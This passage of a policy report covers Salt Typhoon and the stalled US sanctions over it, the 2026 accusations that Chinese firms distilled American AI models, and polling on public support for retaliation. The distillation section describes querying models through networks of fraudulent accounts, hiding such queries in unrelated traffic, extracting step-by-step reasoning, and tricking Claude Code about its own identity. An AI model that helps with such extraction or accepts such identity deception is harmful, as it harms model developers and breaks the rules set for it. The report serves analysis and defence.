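The FBI had also notified at least 600 organizations that the hackers were interested in their systems, according to Defense One (2025), though the hackers did not necessarily get into all of them. The rise from nine to 200 companies partly reflects a wider definition of a victim, since the 200 were not all telephone companies. Even so, officials knew by August 2025 that the campaign was far bigger than they had described in December, and they announced no new penalty. In February 2026 an FBI official said the threat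 was "still very much ongoing", CyberScoop (2026) reported.

### From news story to official accusation

The press, not the U.S. government, determined when the public learned of the campaign. In late August 2024, the Washington Post reported that Chinese hackers had compromised at least two American internet providers. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had hacked several unnamed providers, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon*.

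The story became a scandal on 5 October, when *U.S. Wiretap Systems Targeted in China-Linked Hack* (Krouse, Volz and colleagues, 2024) named AT&T and Verizon and reported a possible breach of the wiretap systems, citing people familiar with the matter.

By the end of October 2024, the FBI and CISA said they were investigating intrusions by "actors affiliated with the People's Republic of China". In November they described the intrusions as a "broad and significant cyber espionage campaign" (CISA 2024). This formal accusation came much faster than those over SolarWinds and the theft of the OPM files. China denied responsibility and accused the United States of hacking other countries.

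### The demands for a response

Congress turned to the companies first. On 10 October, five days after the Journal's story, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) told Verizon, AT&T and Lumen in a letter that the implications of such a breach "would be difficult to overstate".

The most direct call for retaliation came from Mike Waltz, Trump's incoming national security adviser, who told Fox News in December 2024 that "we need to start going on offense", according to The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*. In May 2025 the National Security Council's senior director for cybersecurity said Washington had to find a way to tell China that such hacking was unacceptable. That autumn Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, complained that the United States had not done a good job of sending that message.

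Senator Mark Warner called Salt Typhoon "the worst telecom hack in our nation's history" in September 2026 while introducing a bill with the Republican Ted Cruz, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Despite Warner's strong language, the bill is mild and aimed at the victims. It would create voluntary security standards for telephone companies.

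Trump was one of the hackers' targets, but he did not join the calls for retaliation. In June 2025 the Fox interviewer Maria Bartiromo asked him how he could trust China on economics after it had hacked the telephone system. "You don't think we do that to them?" he replied, according to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*. Before taking office, Biden had personally promised to punish the SolarWinds hackers, but Waltz's words did not commit Trump in the same way.

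### The sanctions of January 2025

On 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned a Chinese cybersecurity company and a Chinese hacker, according to its *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025). The Treasury said the company, Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, had "direct involvement" in the telephone intrusions and strong ties to China's Ministry of State Security. It sanctioned the hacker, Yin Kecheng, who was based in Shanghai and affiliated with the ministry, for a separate breach of the Treasury's own network.

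The Treasury imposed both sanctions under the executive order on hackers that Biden had rewritten the day before. It sanctioned Yin under the new provision on unauthorised access, which covers spying. For Sichuan Juxinhe it cited harm to computers that support critical infrastructure, a ground similar to one in Obama's original order. Officials therefore did not need to say that they were punishing espionage itself, although the FBI had called the campaign espionage.

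Being cut off from American banks and customers probably did little harm to a Sichuan contractor. The Treasury had also sanctioned three other Chinese companies over hacking since March 2024, including one linked to the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon. Those campaigns attracted far less attention than Salt Typhoon but led to much the same penalty. Publicity may have pushed the Treasury to act before Biden left office, but there is little sign that it made the sanctions harsher.

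The State Department offered up to $10 million for information on people who hack American critical infrastructure for a foreign government. The offer was not specific to Salt Typhoon, but in April 2025 the FBI asked the public for tips about the people behind the campaign.

In December 2024 American agencies also joined Australia, Canada and New Zealand in publishing a guide to securing telephone networks. A larger group, including Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan, issued a second advisory in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign* (2025). TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* reported that authorities had linked the hacking to three Chinese companies, including Sichuan Juxinhe. Such advisories help defenders and embarrass China, but do not directly penalize it.

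### The halted sanctions on the Ministry of State Security

On 3 December 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the administration had "put on hold" plans to sanction the MSS and contractors over Salt Typhoon, according to Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency* (2025).

They said the aim was to protect the truce Trump and Xi had reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington had agreed not to impose 100 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing had agreed to delay a licensing system for exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Several people told the Financial Times that the administration wanted stability until the United States depended less on Chinese rare earths. Trump also wanted to visit Beijing the following spring. Stephen Miller, his deputy chief of staff, was responsible for ensuring no department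 endangered the truce.

No official has confirmed the report on the record. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). A Treasury spokesman declined to comment to Axios for *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), and an unnamed official did not deny the report but said the administration was committed to good trade relations without compromising national security.

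Later events fit the report. Reuters reported in June 2026, citing two other anonymous sources, that Washington had also held off adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to its trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions (Global Times, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the administration had revived the sanctions on the ministry.

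Trump raised hacking when he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home, he told reporters that Xi had responded by bringing up American attacks on China. "We spy like hell on them too," Trump said, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). He added that the United States did things to China that Xi did not know about. These remarks could mean that Washington had retaliated in secret, but Trump may have been describing ordinary spying.

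### Trade, the espionage rule and the telephone companies

Trade best explains the halted sanctions, since the officials who described the plan gave that reason. The danger of Chinese retaliation was also real. In August 2026, Beijing responded to a series of American restrictions by barring Chinese entities from doing business with seven American companies and organizations and by tightening controls on drones bound for the United States, according to *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026).

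Trump was not the first president to hold back for the sake of relations with Beijing. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the country in full public view in 2023, the Biden administration delayed export controls and human rights sanctions, according to Reuters' *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon*.

But the truce does not fully explain Trump's inaction over Salt Typhoon. He had been in office for nine months before Busan without penalizing anyone for it, although he was bargaining with China for part of that time. The truce also did not rule out all sanctions. The Associated Press (2026) reported that on 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. Beijing protested and promised unspecified measures.

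The Ding case fits the rule that Washington punishes commercial theft and tolerates espionage. Politicians' phones and lists of wiretap targets are what a spy agency would want, and Trump's remarks about spying resemble what Clapper said about the OPM files in 2015. But the five companies were also much smaller targets than the MSS. Sanctioning a ministry, unlike the commercial dispute of sanctioning a start-up and its investors, would have been an affront to Xi's government just as Trump was planning his visit.

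The espionage rule also has weaknesses. Biden punished Russia partly for SolarWinds, which was also espionage. Leatherman argued that Salt Typhoon's indiscriminate targeting went "well outside the norms of cyberspace operations". Above all, some of Trump's own officials had been ready to sanction the MSS, so they did not think the rule forbade it.

The rule may have mattered more because it made restraint easy to defend. In CyberScoop's *While White House demands deterrence, Trump shrugs*, Michael Daniel, Obama's top cyber adviser, said espionage was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to deter. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University said threats were hard to believe because the United States was known to spy too, and because a penalty would have to outweigh the great value of the information. Trump's officials also worried more about Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, which had broken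 into power grids and water plants and could disrupt them in a war over Taiwan.

Officials and Congress could also respond by blaming the telephone companies, as they had blamed OPM in 2015. In December 2024 Neuberger said the companies had neglected basic security and urged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, to require minimum standards.

Yet the companies faced little lasting pressure either. The FCC voted in November 2025 to roll back the rules prompted by Salt Typhoon, and the Warner–Cruz bill would make its standards voluntary. If Congress had simply redirected its anger from Beijing to the companies, they would likely have ended up with stricter rules.

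In August 2026 a House inquiry concluded that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon had used. Three months later, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the government had been warned four years earlier that weak security in the telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation.

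## Accusations in 2026 that Chinese firms copied American AI models

For much of 2026, American AI companies and then the U.S. government accused Chinese competitors of copying American models. They said Chinese developers had used fake accounts to ask the models millions of questions, then trained their own systems on the answers. This dispute is the closest precedent for a public discovery that a foreign state has stolen a leading American model. In July the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. By early December there was no public sign that the administration had imposed any over the copying, and it had already shelved its planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon.

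### How distillation works

Distillation is training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, and in the original technique the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities. It learned more this way than from correct answers alone, because the probabilities also showed which other answers were nearly right.

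Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't release their models' full probabilities, so a competitor has to use a cruder method. Its engineers send the teacher many questions, save the answers, discard the poor ones and train the student to write similar text. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then train the student to score higher. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the 10,750 bilingual examples to improve an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes several projects of this kind.

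Distillation does not require a break-in. The distiller gets the teacher model's answers through the same service as any customer and never sees its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The distiller still needs a lot of computing power to train a different model that has some of the teacher's skills, whereas a thief who copied the weights could run the original.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models, and American companies block access from certain places. Chinese developers therefore buy access through middlemen who run networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the distillers' questions among unrelated traffic, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within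 hours.

### Whether copying answers is theft

American officials called this theft, but some lawyers disagree. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) considers the kinds of property a distiller might steal and finds that none fits well. Copyright protects a model's code, which distillation does not copy, but not its answers, which have no human author. Distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade secrets must be secret, but anyone with an account can get the answers.

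The strongest legal case against the distillers concerns how they gained access to the models. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids unauthorised access to computers. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking a website's terms of service has generally not been enough to violate the Act. But a distiller who returns under a false identity after a company has cut off access may well be breaking the law. Sokhansanj would use the Act against the fake accounts and avoid giving AI companies a new property right in their models' answers, because they could also use that right against legitimate competitors.

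Sokhansanj acknowledged that the trade-secret argument would be stronger if distillers were obtaining information unavailable to ordinary customers, such as a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence in July that they were. In September, American security agencies said the Chinese firms' tactics included extracting models' step-by-step reasoning. If the agencies meant reasoning that the American companies keep hidden, the case for theft is stronger than Sokhansanj thought.

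The government could punish firms without first winning this argument. To put a firm on the Entity List, the Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. According to Just Security's article in favor of penalties, the existing sanctions order on hackers might also cover distillation, though a new order written for the purpose would be better.

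### The first accusations

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, surprised Washington in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's best. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The Commerce Department had put another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, on the Entity List that month for helping China's military, not for copying models.

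The American companies gave more detail in February 2026. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Google also described attempts to copy its Gemini models.

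Outsiders had little evidence beyond the statements of the companies that claimed to be victims. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's models are among China's best. Sokhansanj took this as a sign that distillation may matter less than the companies suggested. But Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it detected, and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models.

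Congress and the White House both responded in April. Members of the House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, H.R. 8283, on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify firms that extract American models' capabilities and would require a public list of them. A Commerce-led committee would have to vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could freeze their assets but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) defends that discretion on the grounds that a president who can choose when to impose a penalty can bargain with it.

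On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times, but complained that they let foreign firms release cheap competitors. The administration promised to share information with American companies and to "explore a range of measures" to hold those behind the campaigns accountable.

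Kratsios named no company in the memorandum, although Anthropic had named three. The Next Web noted that Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping three weeks later. But on 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats privately to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message.

Reuters revealed in June that an interagency panel had approved the stalled blacklisting of DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in 2025, before Anthropic's disclosures. Officials accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services, according to Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By the time the distillation dispute intensified in July, the administration already had an approved penalty for the best-known suspect, on firmer grounds than copying, and had chosen not to use it.

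### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Moonshot, based in Beijing, released a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, which had come out only in June, in a front-end coding test run by Arena, which compares models. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 cost about 40 percent less than Anthropic's previous flagship and outranked it in Arena's general text ranking. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July so that anyone could run the model. American technology shares fell, as they had after DeepSeek's release.

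Within a week, senior officials were accusing Moonshot by name. According to Quartz (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that the government could sanction foreign developers whose models were "stealing from our great companies". The next day Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information showing that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The White House also alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips. Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft.

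Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open AI development. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the resulting distinction between small-scale or authorized distillation, which is considered normal, and large-scale distillation through fake accounts, which is considered theft. This resembles the older distinction between espionage and commercial theft, since in both cases Washington condemned a foreign practice without giving up its own version of it. American companies also distill models. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally did this to each other.

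China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that the accusations lacked any evidence. Its statement, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. Moonshot had only weeks to learn from Fable 5 after its public launch, which is too little time to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. But a developer can still train a nearly finished model on another model's answers. Kratsios's brief post did not explain how officials knew.

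In July, Commerce Department officials also raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real intellectual-property theft, but it promised nothing specific.

### The advisory of 8 September

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest official accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the current name of Zhipu AI. They said the six had taken billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' work. They repeated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data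 for Kimi K3. They also said that MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies listed the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had copied and the skills the firms wanted, but did not explain how investigators had found out. They wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 and another model, V3, on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But that list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025 and long after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. They also listed GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI had released that model for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a fake account to use it. These problems do not clear the firms, but Chinese officials could use them to cast doubt on the rest of the accusations.

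Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one reason for the developers' progress, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The White House had acknowledged in its memorandum that the copies fell short of the originals.

The agencies thought the firms had probably acted "with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that Beijing had ordered the copying. Reuters found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation in manufacturing but do not tell companies to distill American models. In 2015 Xi had promised not to "knowingly support" commercial hacking, but a government can be aware of hacking without supporting it. Washington had punished North Korea and Russia for the actions of their own intelligence services. Punishing private Chinese companies would have been easier to present as a trade matter, but would have made it harder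 to demand that Beijing answer for what they did.

The agencies recommended that the American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information with each other, and subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful for training.

### What the government did next

Trump received Xi in Washington from 24 September, 16 days after the advisory. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to a channel for handling AI incidents and continued a joint trade board, but made no major breakthroughs. In July the analyst Paul Triolo had told Reuters that heavy penalties on Chinese AI firms could wreck both the AI talks and the summit, but the accusations did not stop either.

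As of mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The government then took three steps against Chinese AI companies within a month, giving a different official reason for each.

| Measure | When | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order to federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them | Dated 24 July, published 20 October | Risk to sensitive government information |
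| Sanctions on five Chinese firms linked to the former Google engineer Linwei Ding | 19 October | An employee's theft of trade secrets |
| Rule restricting remote use of advanced American chips | 16 November | Evasion of existing chip controls |

The order on DeepSeek is dated two days after Kratsios accused Moonshot, but the government did not publish it until nearly a month after Xi went home. The delay may have been procedural, though it also kept a new grievance out of the summit.

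The sanctions in the Ding case punished an ordinary theft of files. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google's network while working there. The State Department said a 2023 law required it to sanction foreigners who took part in or profited from a significant theft of trade secrets. It barred Americans from investing in the five firms, a lighter penalty than freezing all their assets. Unlike Ding's theft, distillation has not led to a conviction, and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets under the 2023 law.

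The rule on chips did more damage to the firms in the advisory. Chinese developers cannot buy the best American chips, so they rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department now requires such centres to identify their users and has tightened licensing for chips bound for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the rule took effect at once, though The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all its foreign computing power could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to a year or more.

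The department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to see Xi again, so fear of upsetting Beijing did not stop every costly measure. Officials may have gone ahead because they could present the rule as closing a loophole for several countries at once, whereas sanctions on Moonshot would have singled out one of China's most admired companies. Trump was still thinking about the relationship. The same day he suggested that, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. "I understand both sides of it," he said.

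By early December there was no public sign that the full House or the Senate had passed H.R. 8283, though supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported that members of both parties had proposed a milder bill in October that would have a federal agency write guidance on stopping distillation.

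### Beijing's threats

China's commerce ministry called the accusations a double standard and said American firms had distilled many Chinese models. In July it promised "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests. After the September advisory, it said it would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

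The ministry's protest on 20 October was mainly about the order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal agencies. The ministry also condemned the sanctions in the Ding case (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The protest was not a response to any penalty for distillation.

Beijing had considered restricting foreigners' access to Chinese models in retaliation, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. That would mostly have hurt American businesses that relied on those models. American AI companies sell little in China, so, according to Just Security's article, any serious retaliation would likely come through limits on critical minerals, which Beijing had already used.

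### Who wanted punishment

OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against cheaper Chinese models, arguing that the models could undermine their businesses, Reuters reported. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that the government could create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to discourage American firms from using them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, was more cautious. He said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's and called distillation "definitely a technical issue".

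FDD Action, an advocacy group, endorsed H.R. 8283, and the committee's unanimous vote suggests that few members of Congress saw any risk in supporting it. Bessent and Kratsios made the public threats, with support from Jacob Helberg at the State Department and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative. Greer's support shows that not all officials who deal with China on trade kept quiet, although concern for the truce reportedly held back the blacklist.

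Sacks led the opposition. He had given up his title as Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He complained that the leading American companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" and wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop". He did not dispute that Chinese firms distilled American models, and had said in 2025 that DeepSeek did so.

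Many American businesses had reason to agree with him. Chinese models accounted for about 60 percent of American companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government not to cut them off from Chinese open models, according to China's commerce ministry. Cloud companies worried about the cost of checking customers under H.R. 8283. In the earlier cases, no comparable group of Americans would have lost something useful if the government had punished the culprit.

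### What publicity did

The government made the best-known accusations and chose when to make them, so their timing cannot show that publicity forced it to act. But officials did not control the companies' disclosures in February or the release of Kimi K3 in July. A memorandum issued two months after the disclosures named no one. Within a week of Kimi K3's release, officials accused Moonshot by name and threatened sanctions, although Anthropic had already accused the company in February. Officials may have received new intelligence in between, but the more obvious change was that a Chinese company had produced a cheap rival to the best American models and share prices had fallen.

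That suggests the pressure came more from companies and investors than from voters. The pressure also appears to have affected what officials said more than what they did, since they did not impose the penalty already approved for DeepSeek.

Public accusations were useful even without penalties. The advisory described what American companies should look for, and the threat of sanctions gave American customers a reason to hesitate before building products on Kimi K3. The American companies' defences seem to have hurt the Chinese firms too. A person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters in November that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model.

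Publicity also made it less clear what had happened. On the day of the April memorandum, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks, but Kratsios had described proxy accounts and tricks to make models reveal proprietary information. Readers who believed that China had broken in and taken the models would have had good reason to wonder why nobody had been punished.

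After the Sony hack, Obama promised a response and imposed sanctions two weeks later. Bessent made a weaker commitment, saying only that sanctions would be "on the table" when distillation crossed the line into theft. His own government would decide whether that had happened.

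## What Americans tell pollsters and researchers about hitting back

Senators, officials and companies made the loudest calls for punishment after the hacks and the copying of AI models. In polls and survey experiments of the American public, most respondents wanted the government to do something about a foreign hack, and most supported sanctions when asked about them directly. Respondents were more divided over hacking back, and wary of military force unless the hack had killed people.

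### Polls taken after real hacks

In 2015, after the OPM breach, the polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 1,026 people about cyberattacks that compromise government data. SecurityWeek reported that 92 percent thought the government should react. Forty-five percent wanted the president to start diplomatic talks to prevent further breaches, about a third wanted trade sanctions, and 31 percent favored diplomatic sanctions on the offending country's officials in the United States. A quarter would have cut off all ties, and only 10 percent wanted the government to hack back. Respondents could evidently pick more than one answer, since the percentages total well over 100.

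The chief executive of Vormetric, the data security company that commissioned the poll, said that sentiments were "clearly running hot", but the largest group of respondents favored talks. President Obama's agreement with Xi Jinping that September was close to what these respondents wanted, except that it did nothing to protect government files.

The SolarWinds poll was larger and asked about a specific hack. Between the disclosure of the hack and Biden's inauguration, researchers asked 2,500 Americans how they would "most prefer" the United States to respond. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42 percent preferred an offensive response, meaning a cyber or physical attack, while 42 percent chose sanctions, 9 percent a public denunciation of Russia and 6 percent no response.

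Sanctions are a form of retaliation, and if they are counted, about 84 percent of respondents wanted to retaliate. The researchers instead classed sanctions as a non-offensive response, a category that over 57 percent preferred, and so concluded that the public largely opposed retaliation. The more cautious half of those who wanted to retaliate chose sanctions, the kind of penalty Biden announced in April 2021.

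Party made little difference. Offensive retaliation was the first choice of 46 percent of Democrats, 43 percent of Republicans and a smaller share of independents. Men and women differed more. A quarter of men and 13 percent of women wanted a physical attack on Russia, while half of women and 32 percent of men chose sanctions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the total. If 59 percent of men and 40 percent of women preferred a cyber or physical attack, the overall share should be near half unless the sample was mostly women.

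A third poll, run by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization, asked about cyberattacks in general. It took place in July 2021, two months after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline company had halted much of the East Coast's gasoline supply. Leffel's *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats, but Are Divided on Best Response* reports that 85 percent supported sanctions on countries that launch cyberattacks and 59 percent supported cyberattacks on those countries' government computers. Fewer supported airstrikes on their military (41 percent) or cyberattacks on their civilian infrastructure (35 percent). Republicans were more supportive of every option, by 8 points on sanctions and 13 on airstrikes.

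### How the question changes the answer

Support for hacking back was 10 percent in the 2015 poll and 59 percent in the 2021 poll. Americans may have become more aggressive, but the pollsters also asked different questions. In 2021 people judged each response separately and could approve of all of them. In 2015 they picked from a list that started, at least in the published results, with diplomacy. In the SolarWinds study, people had to name one favorite, so someone who would have accepted both sanctions and a cyberattack was counted for only one. A senator could therefore truthfully cite the Chicago figures to show that most Americans want to hit back, even though the SolarWinds figures could be cited to show the opposite.

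Support also depends on whether the question names a country. In the spring of 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the polling company YouGov asked whether launching cyberattacks on Russia was a good idea. Only 38 percent said yes, 33 percent said no and 29 percent were unsure, while 68 percent favored economic sanctions. Leffel warns against comparing these results directly with answers to questions that name no country, since people may have been reluctant to take on a powerful adversary in the middle of a war. Still, presidents have to respond to a particular country, often a nuclear-armed one, so questions about unnamed attackers probably make the public look more willing to retaliate than it would be in a crisis with Russia or China.

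People also react more strongly to physical attacks. The SolarWinds researchers described an invented "physical, in-person attack", sponsored by Russia, in which thieves took large amounts of personal information. More than two-thirds of respondents preferred offensive retaliation, compared with 42 percent for the real hack. The comparison is imperfect because the invented case used the word "attack" and specified that the thieves took personal data, but it suggests that many people consider stealing files through a network less serious than stealing them in person.

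The harm Americans fear most is also different from the harm most of these hacks did. In a 2017 Chicago Council survey, 43 percent were most concerned about damage to infrastructure, 34 percent about theft of personal information and 22 percent about theft of classified government information. Foreign spies mainly want secrets, the category the fewest people chose. The OPM hackers did take personal information, but from federal employees and their families, a small part of the population.

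Many people barely notice a spying campaign. Only 48 percent of the SolarWinds respondents had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it, although it had led to a public dispute between the president and his secretary of state. A week after the Colonial Pipeline attack, 85 percent of Americans knew about it, according to a YouGov poll that Leffel cites. The two questions differ, but drivers could see the effects of the pipeline attack at gas stations.

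Among people who had followed the SolarWinds news, 39 percent wanted to respond with a cyberattack, compared with 27 percent of the rest. Of these polls, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of publicity. News coverage may make people want to hit back, or people who already care about national security may read more about hacks. A single poll cannot separate these explanations.

### Deaths, money and the means of attack

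Experiments handle that kind of problem better. In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story, give each to a randomly chosen group and compare the groups' answers. Because the groups are random, differences in their answers should come from differences in the story.

Sarah Kreps and Debak Das, political scientists at Cornell, ran what they believed to be the first study of its kind on public attitudes to hacking. For *Warring from the virtual to the real* (Kreps and Das, 2017), they recruited 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them different versions of a story about a hack blamed on Russia. Hackers attacked banks and wiped out Americans' savings in half the versions, and caused deadly meltdowns at nuclear power plants in the other half. The scale varied from hundreds of victims to thousands and from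 $3 billion in losses to $30 billion. The researchers also varied how sure intelligence officials were that Russia was responsible and whether both parties accepted their assessment.

Deaths from a cyberattack raised support for airstrikes on Russia by about 32 percentage points but had no effect on support for sanctions or a similar cyberattack in return. Larger attacks raised support for airstrikes by almost 4 points, just short of statistical significance. Kreps and Das concluded that people could not really tell a very large attack from an enormous one.

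Across all versions, 90 percent of Democrats, 81 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of independents supported sanctions. About a third of each group supported airstrikes. The party gap on sanctions was modest even though Democrats were far more hostile to Russia. Kreps and Das suspect that fear of escalation with a nuclear power narrowed the differences. The high support for sanctions suggests that a president who imposes them after a hack will seldom face much opposition from voters, whatever the hackers did. This includes hacks that cause no mass deaths, like all the real cases.

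The experiment's obvious weakness is that a meltdown differs from a bank theft in more than its death toll, since radiation frightens people in a way that other causes of death may not. Kreps and Das acknowledged that the two stories differed in kind but thought this nearly inevitable in a test of the effect of deaths. Their volunteers were also not representative of Americans, although this matters less for comparing groups than for estimating how many people hold a view.

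Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, then tested whether the means of attack matters in a survey of about 1,000 people that described cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks with the same consequences. In their summary for Good Authority, a political science website, they reported that Americans were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack. People were reluctant to use force even when the cyberattack had killed thousands, but "remarkably bellicose" when a conventional or nuclear attack had done the same.

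They also found that the public would not support a long and damaging cyberwar, often because people feared that the United States would suffer more than its adversaries, since it depends more on the internet. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, concluded that voters may put extra pressure on leaders to keep a cyber conflict under control. Public pressure could therefore work in the opposite direction from what senators usually assume.

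Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave used a conjoint experiment to learn which features of an attack mattered most. In this method, researchers describe each invented case as a list of features, and a computer chooses each feature at random. One respondent might read about a terrorist group that attacks a hospital and kills several people, and another about a government agency that costs a business billions of dollars. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate in a single experiment how much each one changes people's answers.

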